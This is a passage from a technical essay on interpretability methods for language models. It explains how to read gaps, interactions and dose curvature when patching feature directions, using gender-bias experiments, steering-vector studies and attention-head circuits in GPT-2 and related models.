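Both averages are hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the prompts were before patching. A *normalized* gap divides by that difference. At the double dose, the normalized absolute gap is 1.318/7.990, or 16%. Normalizing lets us compare observables with different scales, but it hides the scale itself, and it can be very misleading if we divide pair by pair. When two prompts differ by only 0.1 logits, a gap of 1 logit becomes 1,000%. In at least one of Dunefsky and Cohan's pairs, the male prompt scored higher than the female one. We know this because the signed and absolute differences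 before patching would otherwise be equal, but they are 7.958 and 7.990. Dividing one mean by another, as in the 30% figure, avoids most of these problems.

Some researchers instead count *flips*, cases where the patch changes which answer the model prefers. This discards a lot of information. Tigges and colleagues found that the sentiment direction from one clustering method recovered 22% of the logit difference on real reviews but flipped only 15% of the answers. A direction trained to have a large effect when patched recovered 47% and flipped 54%. The second direction recovered about twice as much but flipped more than three times as many answers, because many of its shifts were just large enough to move the logit difference across zero.

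### The same shift spoils pronouns

Dunefsky and Cohan also tried the double dose of the occupation direction on their pronoun prompts, such as "So, [NAME] really is a great friend, isn't". The model's gendered answer is correct for these prompts, so a debiasing method should not change it. The patch moved the mean score for male names from −5.139 to 4.879, close to the 5.040 for female names. A score of −5.139 means odds of about 170 to 1 for " he" over " she". After the patch, the odds were about 130 to 1 for " she".

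They conclude that if a model uses the same feature for wanted and unwanted outputs, shifting the feature may inevitably damage both. The pronoun and occupation directions are nearly parallel, which fits this conclusion. The patch again recovered 98% of the average difference, while the mean absolute gap was 2.148 logits, or 21% of the original difference. They give no result for pronouns at dose 1, so we don't know whether the 30% is typical of this direction or particular to occupations.

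The mean score after the double dose is 4.879 for both occupations and pronouns, which is surprising for two different observables on different prompts. Each mean agrees with the gap beside it, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is worth rechecking with the published code.

### Setting the projection or adding a fixed vector

Many steering experiments add the same vector to every prompt. This is simpler because it doesn't need a counterfactual prompt for each base prompt, and it lends itself to comparing equal pushes in opposite directions. In Dunefsky's earlier post *Automatically finding feature vectors in the OV circuits*, adding 50 times the pronoun direction for a head in layer 13 raised the pronoun observable by 12.7 logits, but subtracting the same vector lowered it by only 4.1. In a linear model, the two effects would be equal and opposite. Dunefsky attributes such differences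 to attention weights and to later heads that read the same vector differently.

The size of a fixed vector is arbitrary and can easily be far too large. For a head in layer 17, subtracting 50 times the direction changed the observable by about 100 logits, roughly ten times the difference between male and female names. The model's behavior after such a large change may have little to do with how it processes real names. Setting the projection to its value on another prompt at least keeps that one number within its normal range.

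Adding the same vector to every prompt's activation creates gaps even in a linear model. Suppose the output equals the projection, two base prompts have projections of −3 and −1, and both counterfactual prompts have a projection of 4. The correct shifts are 7 and 5. If we add the average shift of 6 to both, the outputs are 3 and 5, and the gaps are 1 and −1. Setting the projection separately for each pair avoids these gaps, so it is better for a linearity test.

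### One token or all of them

Dunefsky and Cohan patched only the name token, which is also where the derivation of their direction starts. But by layer 6, the later tokens have already passed through several attention layers that could have copied the gender from the name, and the patch leaves any such copies unchanged.

Research on sentiment provides evidence that the choice of token positions to patch can matter. Tigges and colleagues found that models collect sentiment information at tokens with no sentiment of their own, such as commas and the word "movie". When they removed the sentiment direction from all activations, a model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying real reviews. When they removed it only at commas, the model lost 36%.

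The alternative is to patch every position, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) does with several features at once. The two prompts must then line up token by token. Single-token names make this easy, and Tigges and colleagues paired real phrases with equal numbers of tokens. For model responses to prompts of different lengths, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) matches positions within the response. It swapped whole activations, and patching one group of tokens recovered about 11% of the change in the output distribution in each of two models. Adding a second group raised this to 16% in one and 19% in the other.

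Patching at every position also has a drawback. The direction is derived from what a head reads at the name token, and the same dot product could measure something else at a comma. For a derived direction, it is better to patch only the name token first, then all positions in a second run. If the gap is much smaller in the second run, other tokens were carrying part of the feature.

### Early or late layers

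An early patch is a harder test because more of the model's nonlinear computation comes after it. A small gap just before the unembedding would be unsurprising, since only the final normalization is left. A layer can also be too late for the chosen token, because once the attention heads have copied information from the name, shifting the activation at the name no longer changes what they copied. The gap would then be large even if everything downstream were linear.

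For a direction derived along a path, patching at the start of the path avoids this problem. A direction from labelled data has no such obvious place, so it makes sense to try every layer and report all the results. Reporting only the best result makes the direction look better than it is, particularly if the tester chooses the layer using the test prompts. When Tigges and colleagues took directions from template sentences and tested them on real reviews, layers near the middle tended to work best.

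### Which prompt to use as the base

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching from a female prompt into a male one can give a different result from patching the other way. Suppose a model gives a high score only if two features of the name both have their female values, and our direction captures one of them. Patching that feature's female value into a male prompt does nothing, because the other feature still has its male value, so the patch recovers 0% of the difference. Patching its male value into a female prompt removes the high score completely, which counts as 100%. If either feature were enough by itself, the two percentages would be swapped.

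In a linear model, the share recovered is the same in both directions, even if the output also depends on other features. The reverse patch is therefore an extra test of linearity, and it takes little additional compute because the unpatched runs already exist. Dunefsky and Cohan report results only with male prompts as the base.

### Reporting each pair

Averages can hide much more than the cancelling in the GPT-Neo results. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) added fixed mean-difference vectors to Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. On average, the vectors made the intended answer more likely, but they made it less likely on about a third of the individual prompts. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

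Explanations for this differ. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, by Braun and colleagues, attributes the problem to using a straight direction for a representation that isn't linear. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) traces much of the variation between prompts to superficial biases, such as whether the intended answer is option A or option B. If that is right, a wide spread doesn't by itself mean that the model is nonlinear, since the vector may have picked up the wrong feature. Braun and colleagues are unsure whether their findings apply to methods that use projections instead of a constant shift.

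It takes almost no extra work to plot each pair's patched output against its counterfactual output. If the gap is zero, all the points lie on the diagonal. The plot also shows whether the patch works for one template and fails for another, which can't be seen from the mean scores.

### A random direction as a control

Damage to the model can look like recovery on the bias score, as it can on any logit difference. A patch that left the model with no preference among the six occupations would bring the score to 0, which would count as recovering 2.947/7.958, or 37%, of the difference. The real patch at dose 1 recovered 30% and left the score at −0.549, so this result alone doesn't rule out damage.

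The usual control is to repeat the patch along a random direction. When Tigges and colleagues did this, they recovered only 0.4% of the logit difference on template reviews and 0.1% on real ones. A result near zero offers little reassurance if we simply put a random direction into the feature-patch formula, because the formula then almost guarantees it. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the projection of the difference between two activations on a random direction is typically only about 1/45 of that difference's length (the square root of 2,048 is about 45). The random patch therefore barely moves the activation. Even in a linear model, it would recover on average only 1/2,048 of the logit difference, or 0.05%.

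A fairer control shifts the activation by the same distance as the real patch. We compute d with the real direction y, pick a random direction r of length 1, and add d r to the base activation. We repeat this for many random directions. Linear effects average out because r and −r are equally likely. If the average score still moves towards zero, shifts of this size are damaging the model.

The control should also match the claim. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* compares patching its chosen tokens with patching the same number of random tokens, and finds that the chosen tokens recover 2.3 to 8.1 times as much. This control supports the choice of tokens, but it couldn't support a claim about a direction.

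Dunefsky and Cohan report no random-direction control. Their patch at double strength partly makes up for this, since damage from patching might bring the score to around 0 but is unlikely to raise it to 4.879.

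## Separating nonlinearity from missing information

Dunefsky and Cohan point out that there would be no gap if the model were linear and its output depended only on the feature. A gap therefore means that either the output responds nonlinearly to the feature, or the two names differ in other ways that affect the output but are not changed by the patch, or both.

Let s be the value of the feature, and r everything else that differs between the two runs, including the rest of the activation at the patched token and the activations at other tokens. The feature patch sets s to its counterfactual value and leaves r at its base value.

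### Four toy models

| Model | s and r go from | Base output | Patched output | Counterfactual output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 2s | −1 to 1 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Y = 2s + 3r | −1 to 1 | −5 | −1 | 5 | 6 |
| Y = s³ | −1 to 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y = s + 2sr | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Nonlinearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. The model Y = 2s + 3r is linear but has the largest gap in the table, because the patch doesn't change r and so misses the 6 units that r contributes. The model Y = s³ is nonlinear but has no gap, because Y depends only on s and the patch sets s to exactly the right value.

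In Y = s + 2sr, the gap does come from nonlinearity. For any fixed r, the output is linear in s with a slope of 1 + 2r, which is 1 in the base run and 3 in the counterfactual run. Changing r alone has no effect when s is 0. The gap of 2 is therefore entirely an interaction effect, which arises only when s and r change together.

Someone who saw only the gaps could not tell which of these models was linear.

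### When a gap does imply nonlinearity

If we patch along the gradient of the output with respect to x, the activation at the patched site, a nonzero gap would prove that the output isn't linear in x. Suppose the output is linear, so that it equals a + w·x, where a is a constant and w is a fixed vector. The gradient is then w, and we patch along y = w/|w|. This shifts x by d y, where d = (x_cf − x_base)·y, and changes the output by d(w·y) = d|w| = w·(x_cf − x_base). The output differs between the two prompts by exactly this amount, so the gap is zero.

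This proof needs two conditions:

- The direction y is parallel to the full gradient of the output at the patched site.
- The two runs differ nowhere else.

If both hold, a gap larger than rounding error in a single pair of prompts is enough. The tester can compute the gradient at any activation, because in a linear model it is the same everywhere.

The condition on where the runs differ is strict. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call a set of activations a *cut* if the output depends only on those activations and on things that are the same in both runs. All the token positions at one layer form a cut if the two prompts line up token by token. The last token's activation after the final block is also a cut. A single position in the middle of the model, such as GPT-Neo's name token before layer 6, usually isn't a cut, because later tokens may already hold copies of its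 information.

A tester can meet this condition by patching every position along its own gradient, or by patching the name token before the first layer, where nothing else differs if the prompts share a template and each name is one token. The second option tests the whole model, so a gap is less surprising.

### Why a direction from one path isn't enough

Dunefsky and Cohan's direction also fails the gradient condition, because they derived it from one path, which begins with a single head in layer 6. The activation at the name token also feeds the other 15 heads in that layer, the MLP and, through the residual stream, every later layer. The full gradient is the sum of the directions for all these paths, and it includes the activation's effect on attention weights, which the derivation holds constant.

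The earlier example with two-dimensional activations shows how much this can matter. The direct route to the unembedding had the direction (3, 0), and the route through the head had the direction (3, 6). Suppose the activation is at the last token, so it takes both routes, and the head gives this token a fixed attention weight of 0.5. The full gradient is then (3, 0) + 0.5 × (3, 6) = (4.5, 3).

Suppose the activation is (0, 1) in the base run, where the output is 3, and (2, 1) in the counterfactual run, where the output is 12. A patch along the head's direction moves the activation to (0.4, 1.8) and the output to 7.2, which is still 4.8 short of the counterfactual output, out of an original difference of 9. This model is linear, so the gap comes only from patching along the direction for one path. Patching along (4.5, 3) would close it.

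One backward pass computes the full gradient of the occupation observable, but this gradient includes everything about a name that makes " nurse" more or less likely, such as the age or nationality it suggests. Patching along it instead of the gender direction would test whether the output is linear in the activation. A tester who wants to know about gender must stay with the gender direction and find another way to interpret the gap.

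### The reverse patch

The missing information comes from one more run. The reverse patch runs the model on the counterfactual prompt but gives the feature its base value, replacing x_cf with x_cf − d y. The tester now has the output for all four combinations of s and r. Write s₀ and r₀ for the base values and s₁ and r₁ for the counterfactual values, and define:

- feature effect = Y(s₁, r₀) − Y(s₀, r₀)
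- effect of the rest = Y(s₀, r₁) − Y(s₀, r₀)
- interaction = Y(s₁, r₁) − Y(s₁, r₀) − Y(s₀, r₁) + Y(s₀, r₀)

If we add these up, everything cancels except Y(s₁, r₁) − Y(s₀, r₀), the total difference between the prompts:

total effect = feature effect + effect of the rest + interaction

The gap is what remains after we subtract the feature effect:

gap = effect of the rest + interaction

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves this result for an attention head or MLP layer, with r as everything that bypasses that component. The algebra uses only the four outputs, so the result also holds when s is one direction of an activation.

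| Model | Feature effect | Effect of the rest | Interaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 2s | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = 2s + 3r | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Y = s³ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = s + 2sr | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The interaction distinguishes the two models with gaps. If the output is linear in the activations at all positions of the patched layer together, the interaction is zero for every direction y. A nonzero interaction therefore proves nonlinearity even if y isn't the full gradient and the runs differ elsewhere, which makes it a much better test than the gap.

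The interaction equals the feature's effect in the counterfactual run minus its effect in the base run, so it detects when the feature's effect changes with its surroundings. The output can still be linear in the feature within each run, as it is for Y = s + 2sr. The reverse patch doesn't reveal the nonlinearity in Y = s³, because curvature along the feature affects neither the gap nor the interaction. We have to vary the size of the shift to detect this curvature.

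### What the gender experiment leaves undecided

Dunefsky and Cohan patched female values into male prompts but report no run in the other direction. Their mean gap of 5.56 logits therefore adds together the effects of nonlinearity and missing information, and the size of each is unknown.

We can still work out what the result of the reverse patch would have been in two cases. If there were no interaction on average, removing the female feature value from the female prompts would lower the mean bias score by the same 2.398 logits that adding it to the male prompts gained, from 5.011 to 2.613. If the remaining gap of 5.56 logits were all interaction, the rest of the name would have no effect by itself, and the score would fall to the male average of −2.947. Other results are possible. For example, the rest of the name could have an effect larger than 5.56 logits that a negative interaction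 partly cancels.

In the first case, the gap would come only from missing information, such as other properties of female names that also make " nurse" more likely. That would fit the high correlation between the dot product and the output, because these properties would vary with gender across the 200 names. I think missing information probably accounts for a good part of the gap, but I can't confirm this from the published numbers. The response to the double dose suggests some curvature, but not how much of the gap it explains.

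### Patching the full activation

If the effect of the rest is large, the next thing to find out is where the rest is. It could be in other directions of the same activation or at other token positions. To separate these, we run the model on the base prompt again and replace the entire activation at the patched token with x_cf. The gap then splits into two parts:

gap = (counterfactual output − full-patch output) + (full-patch output − feature-patch output)

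The difference between the counterfactual and full-patch outputs comes from other positions, and the difference between the full-patch and feature-patch outputs comes from other directions at the patched token. Suppose the output is 2s + 3p + 4c, where s is the feature's value, p stands for the other directions and c for the other positions, and all three go from −1 in the original input to 1 in the counterfactual. The feature patch gives −5, the full patch gives 1 and the counterfactual output is 9. The feature-patch output is therefore 14 below the counterfactual output, with 8 of that from other positions and 6 from other directions.

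Tanyel and Ayvaz give a real example with Qwen2.5-0.5B, using movie reviews in which both an adjective and a verb carry the sentiment. Patching the full activation at either word in layer 2 moved the output only about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the other word still had its base value. We should not expect patching any direction at just one of these words to close the gap.

Information can also move to other positions as the model runs. In a movie review, for example, sentiment collects at the word "movie". Tigges and colleagues traced this to a circuit of nine attention heads in GPT-2 small. Some heads copy sentiment from the adjective and verb to "movie", and others then read from all three words to predict how the review ends.

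Patching the full activations at *all* positions of a layer must reproduce the counterfactual output exactly, whatever the model computes afterwards, so it is a useful check on the code. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, the code is probably patching the wrong layer or the prompts are misaligned.

When the model is nonlinear, both parts of the split can include interactions. The tester can measure these separately by treating the feature, the other directions and the other positions as three switches, each with a base and a counterfactual setting. That makes eight combinations, of which we already have five: the two ordinary runs, the feature patch, the reverse patch and the full patch. The other three are:

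- the base run with x_cf − d y at the patched token, which changes only the other directions
- the counterfactual run with x_base at the patched token, which changes only the other positions
- the counterfactual run with x_base + d y at the patched token, which changes everything except the other directions

Adding and subtracting the eight outputs gives three separate effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. Each further switch doubles the number of runs, so this is practical only for a few switches.

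### When the patch overshoots

The full patch is also a natural reference for judging the feature patch's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if we divide an activation into perpendicular components and patch each one separately, the effects sum to that of the full patch. This is exact in a linear model and an approximation otherwise. One component can therefore have a larger effect than the full patch if the others move the output in the opposite direction.

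For example, if Y = 2s − r and both s and r go from −1 to 1, the output rises from −1 to 1, but patching only s raises it to 3. The gap is 1 − 3 = −2, although the model is linear. So neither a negative nor a positive gap is evidence of nonlinearity.

Overshooting is especially common when the direction comes from training. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that patching along it produces the counterfactual answer, and under the usual training objective, the score keeps improving as the effect grows. At the last activation before the output in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching along a direction trained this way moved the output three times as far as changing the whole prompt did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained directions to match the total effect instead, which brought the patching effect close to the total across fourteen models. But the small gap that remains isn't evidence of linearity,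 because the directions were trained to close it.

### Interaction as averaged curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show what the interaction measures mathematically. The Hessian of a function is the matrix of its second derivatives, and each entry gives the rate at which the slope along one coordinate changes as another coordinate moves. Stack the activations at all positions of the layer into one long vector, and let y be zero at every position except the patched one. If δ is the change in everything except the feature, then

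interaction = d yᵀH̄δ

Here H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the activations in the four runs. For Y = s + 2sr, the slope along s is 1 + 2r, which increases by 2 for each unit increase in r. Both s and r change by 1, so the interaction is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, as in the table.

Under the formula, an interaction may be small because the feature hardly changes, the rest hardly changes, or the model has little curvature between them. A zero interaction can also be misleading, since positive and negative curvature may cancel in the average. For example, if Y = sr² and both variables go from −1 to 1, the interaction is zero because s has the same effect at r = −1 as at r = 1, even though s has no effect at r = 0.

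Attention is one of several sources of this curvature in transformers, because a head multiplies an attention weight by the value it copies. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) shows that when the two factors of such a product change by δ₁ and δ₂, the combined change includes a term δ₁δ₂ that appears in neither separate effect. Suppose a head's contribution is 0.2 × 5 = 1 in the base run and 0.6 × 10 = 6 in the counterfactual run. Changing only the attention weight adds 2, and changing only the copied value adds 1. Changing both adds 5, so the interaction accounts for the remaining 2.

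Normalization is another source of interaction. In the table of normalized outputs at the beginning, going from (0, 3) to (4, 7.5) raises the output from 0 to 0.47, while patching only the first entry raises it to 0.80. The gap of −0.33 is all interaction, because changing the second entry has no effect while the first is zero.

A bigger shift can't correct for an interaction. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) makes the general point that rescaling a sum of separate effects never produces a product of two changes. In Y = s + 2sr, tripling the shift closes the gap for a pair in which r goes from 0 to 1, but doubling closes it if r goes only to 0.5. A multiplier that works on average would still be wrong for most pairs, so the near-zero mean gap at GPT-Neo's double dose is not evidence that interactions are small.

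### How large interactions are in real models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions for every attention head on five tasks, using models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They patched each head in both directions and ranked the heads by effect size in each direction. In a linear model, the two rankings would be identical.

In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in whether one word is singular or plural. It was 0.603 for a gender-bias task, the closest of the five to Dunefsky and Cohan's experiment. For a task in which the model must complete text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, the correlation was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

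Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this pattern to how similar the two prompts are in meaning, because similar prompts should produce small changes in the activations and therefore small interactions. For six heads in GPT-2 small, they also found that the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far they moved the head's output, as the formula predicts.

But similarity is hard to judge in advance. The year task only replaces the last two digits of the starting year with 01, yet it has some of the lowest correlations. Changing only a name therefore doesn't guarantee a small interaction.

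Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested indirect object identification, in which the model should complete prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with " Mary". Earlier research had identified 26 heads in GPT-2 small that take part in this task, including three *name movers* that copy the right name to the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired 1,000 such prompts with versions in which all the names were replaced and none was repeated. They measured the output as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one.

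| Head | Effect when patched into the prompt without a repeated name | Interaction | Effect in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 (name mover) | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 (name mover) | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 (detects repetition) | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |

Head L9H9 (layer 9, head 9) ranks first of 144 when patched one way and twelfth the other way. The effect of L9H6 even changes sign, since inserting its output into the other prompt helps, but removing it from the original prompt also improves the answer. Patching L5H5 alone does almost nothing, because later heads need other information to use its output. If a feature direction behaved like L5H5, patching it would recover about 0% of the difference and leave a large gap, even though the feature matters a great deal.

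These results are for whole heads, and the interactions for single directions could be larger or smaller. Still, the results make it hard to assume that a gap is due only to missing information.

Interactions were much rarer in transformers compiled with Tracr, which turns short programs into transformer weights. Researchers use these models to check interpretability methods because they know what the models compute. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, every interaction was smaller than 0.00001. Tracr stores each variable in its own set of directions, orthogonal to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects usually add up. A method for interpreting gaps could therefore fail on trained models even if it works on compiled ones.

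### Backup heads

Redundancy can also produce an interaction, and it can hide a gap. Suppose the output is 1 if either s or r is 1, and 0 if both are 0, so Y = s + r − sr. When both go from 0 to 1, the feature effect is 1, the effect of the rest is 1 and the interaction is −1. The last two cancel, so the gap is zero and the model looks as if it used only s. The reverse patch, which returns s to 0 but keeps r at 1, leaves the output at 1, so the model looks as if it didn't use s at all. We need both runs to see that either s or r alone is enough to make the output 1.

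*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that the same holds for circuits. If some components are redundant and others work only together, neither direction of patching finds them all.

Real models have redundancy of this kind. A *backup head* does little in a normal run but takes over when another head stops working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each head alone.

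The compensation is partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which backups restored about 70% of the original component's contribution, so the component still appeared to matter, but less than it really did. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found partial compensation on ordinary text across model sizes and families.

According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads that normally suppress the name the model is about to predict explain 39% of the compensation for the missing name movers. Without the name movers, the model predicts that name less strongly, so these heads suppress it less.

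Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that a negative interaction is not always a sign of a backup. Four of the backup heads behave like name movers and have negative interactions, but three of them had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another backup, L10H2, had an interaction of only −0.07, but its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were removed. A head's interaction with all the other components combined doesn't show which of them is responsible.

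To identify a backup, we have to remove the suspected primary component and measure the other components again. Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small and ranked every remaining head by how much its effect grew. A known backup ranked above a head not known to be a backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. For a feature direction, we can repeat the feature patch with the suspected backup's output fixed at its base value. If the patch's effect changes, that component was responding to the patch.

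### Why the interaction is worth reporting

Interactions may carry useful information, though researchers who want a single number for a feature's importance may see them as noise to remove. Epidemiologists have had the same debate about effects that pass through an intermediate cause. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue that the interaction often corresponds to something real. For instance, acid reflux can damage the esophagus. In their simplified account, this damage leads to cancer only if the reflux continues, because otherwise it heals. Radiation damage that causes infertility is permanent, so the infertility remains even if the exposure stops. In these examples, an interaction distinguishes reversible damage from permanent damage, and a doctor would want to know which one a patient had.

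Vaidyanathan and colleagues make a similar case for language models. Neither patching direction avoids the problem. When they ranked heads by their effects in the original prompt, they undervalued the name movers and several backups, and when they used effects in the other prompt, they missed most of the heads that detect repeated names. The interaction explains why the rankings disagree, and researchers can use its size to see when a conclusion may depend on the prompt.

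A linearity test especially should keep the interaction and report it next to the feature effect and the effect of the rest of the activation, because the interaction is the part of the gap that proves the model is nonlinear.

We can learn only a limited amount from the size of an interaction, which depends on the pair of prompts as well as the model. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead of replacing all of them, the interactions in GPT-2 small nearly disappeared, and the rank correlation rose from 0.509 to 0.919. They also warn that these interactions were easy to interpret because earlier work had sorted the heads into groups with distinct functions. In a model where many components share a function, one interaction may combine several mechanisms.

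Like the gap, the interaction is worth reporting for each pair because effects can differ greatly between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the effect of patching the head into the other prompt had a standard deviation larger than its average size.

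## Varying the dose to detect curvature

To detect curvature along the feature, we keep the prompt and the direction fixed and patch at several doses. Dose 0 is the ordinary run on the base prompt, dose 1 moves the projection to its counterfactual value, and dose 2 moves it twice as far. We need more than one patch because a single patch gives only two points, which a line always fits, and the reverse patch doesn't reveal curvature along the feature.

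### The second difference

Suppose the output is linear in the activation x at the patched site, so that it equals a + w·x. At dose t, the patched activation is x_base + t d y, and the output is

Y(t) = a + w·x_base + t d(w·y)

In a linear model, each unit of dose adds the same amount, d(w·y). If the direction y misses most of what matters to the output, w·y is small and so is every step, but the steps are still equal. If later tokens already hold copies of the name's gender, their contribution is part of a and doesn't depend on the dose. So missing information can cause a gap, but not unequal steps.

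The *second difference* is the second step minus the first:

[Y(2) − Y(1)] − [Y(1) − Y(0)] = Y(2) − 2Y(1) + Y(0)

If the measured curvature differs from zero by more than rounding error on even one prompt, the output isn't linear in the activation. The counterfactual prompt only sets the size of the dose, and its output doesn't enter the formula.

Three of the toy models from before show how this compares with the interaction. The dose changes s, while r keeps its base value.

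| Model | Dose 0 | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Second difference | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 2s + 3r | −5 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = s³ | −1 | 1 | 27 | 24 | 0 |
| Y = s + 2sr | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The linear model passes both tests despite its gap. Each nonlinear model passes one test and fails the other, so a tester needs to run both.

### The gender experiment

Dunefsky and Cohan tested doses 0, 1 and 2 on their occupation prompts, the minimum needed to compute a second difference. The mean bias scores were −2.947, −0.549 and 4.879, so raising the dose from 0 to 1 added 2.40 logits and raising it from 1 to 2 added 5.43. The second difference is 3.03 logits.

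This is an average over 300 pairs, but it still proves that the model is nonlinear. The second difference of the averages equals the average of the second differences, which would be zero if every pair had a straight response. It is positive, so at least some pairs must curve upwards.

We can't tell from this result which layer is responsible, because everything from layer 6 to the logits comes after the patch. We also can't tell where along the direction the curve bends. Half of the range lies beyond dose 1, the female name's own projection, so the response could be straight up to that point and steepen only after it. A run at dose 0.5 would settle this.

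A response can curve sharply and still have no gap at dose 1, so the 3.03 logits are also not a share of the 5.56-logit gap at that dose.

Doubling the dose brought the mean score close to the female mean because the response happened to curve upwards by the right amount. A straight line through the first two scores reaches the female mean at a dose of 3.3, but the actual response got there at about 2. Another feature or layer would need a correction factor other than 2.

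### Choosing doses and fitting a line

Detecting curvature takes at least three doses, but three can miss an S-shaped curve. If s goes from −1 to 1 as the dose goes from 0 to 1, and the output is s³, then doses of 0, 0.5 and 1 give outputs of −1, 0 and 1, which lie on a straight line.

A more thorough test would go like this:

1. Measure the projection on the feature direction for every prompt in the dataset, to find the range that real prompts cover.
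2. Choose at least five doses inside that range and a few beyond it, including some negative ones. For the gender prompts, these might be −0.5, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2.
3. For each prompt separately, fit a line to the doses inside the range and plot the residuals (the actual outputs minus the line).
4. Report the slope and the curvature as separate numbers, both in logits, and show how they vary between prompts.

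Doses beyond the feature's normal range show how far the response stays linear, but a bend there may only mean that the model is handling an activation unlike any it normally produces. Doses that are too close together can hide curvature, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short distance. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) found that straight-line forecasts of the change in GPT-2's loss generally worked better for small perturbations than for large ones. Halving the spacing between doses also cuts the second difference to about a quarter, which can make it too small to distinguish from rounding error. In the 16-bit bfloat16 format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so running the model in 32-bit precision is safer.

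Negative doses let an experimenter compare equal pushes in opposite directions. Adding and subtracting Dunefsky's pronoun vector, for example, had unequal effects, which gave a second difference of 8.6 logits. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a similar result for features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many candidate features. Removing one of these features affected the model's performance much more than doubling it did.

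The residuals matter because a line can fit well even when the response is curved. The best line through the three gender scores has a slope of 3.91 logits per dose and an r² of 0.95, even though the second unit of dose raised the score more than twice as much as the first. The residuals of 0.5, −1.0 and 0.5 show the curvature clearly. The slope also depends on which doses we include, since a line through doses 0 and 1 alone has a slope of 2.40.

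### When the average is straight

Averaging across prompts can hide curvature. Suppose doses 0, 1 and 2 give outputs of 0, 1 and 4 on one prompt and 0, 3 and 4 on another. The averages are 0, 2 and 4, so the mean response is linear even though the two prompts have second differences of 2 and −2. Slopes can also cancel. If the output rises by 3 logits per dose on one prompt and falls by 1 on another, the average rises by 1 logit per dose, which matches neither prompt.

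Research on steering often reports this kind of average. One example is *steerability*, the slope of a line fitted to the mean logit difference at several steering strengths. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computes it from seven multiples of a mean-difference vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, and averages over the test prompts before fitting the line. One slope per dataset is enough to rank the 36 datasets, but it can't show whether the response is linear or whether steering affects the prompts similarly. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, which introduced steerability, steering moved the logit difference the wrong way for almost half of the inputs in many datasets.

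A linear model would also produce these reversals, so they are not evidence of nonlinearity. The prompts are multiple-choice questions whose intended answer is sometimes "A" and sometimes "B", and the measured quantity is the logit of the intended answer minus the logit of the other answer. In a linear model, adding a fixed vector changes the logit of "A" relative to "B" by the same amount on every prompt. If the intended answers are evenly split, steering therefore raises the measured difference on half of the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half, so the average slope is zero. For steering to work on average here, the model must combine the vector with the letters' meanings in each prompt, which is an interaction.

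*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) comes close to testing for curvature directly. It adds a mean-difference direction, computed from Yes/No verdicts on whether answers were correct, at seven doses between −1 and 1. One unit is the standard deviation of the training activations along the direction, so the doses are scaled to the activations' normal range. Adding the direction three quarters of the way through the model raised the logit difference between "correct" and "incorrect" by 2.39 per unit when the model answered Yes or No. The slope was 1.30 when it answered with letters and 0.46 when the letters' meanings were swapped. Slopes were at most 0.0003 for random directions and 0.005 for directions fitted to shuffled labels.

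In a linear model, the two slopes for letters would be equal and opposite. We can split the measured slopes, 1.30 and 0.46, into a part that follows the meaning, (1.30 + 0.46)/2 = 0.88, and a part that follows the letter, (1.30 − 0.46)/2 = 0.42. When the vector was added halfway through the model, the slopes were 0.61 and 0.49, so the part that follows the letter was 0.06. When it was added at 90% of the depth, the slope for swapped letters was negative. We would expect this if later layers translate the verdict into a letter, because a vector added late has fewer layers left to translate it.

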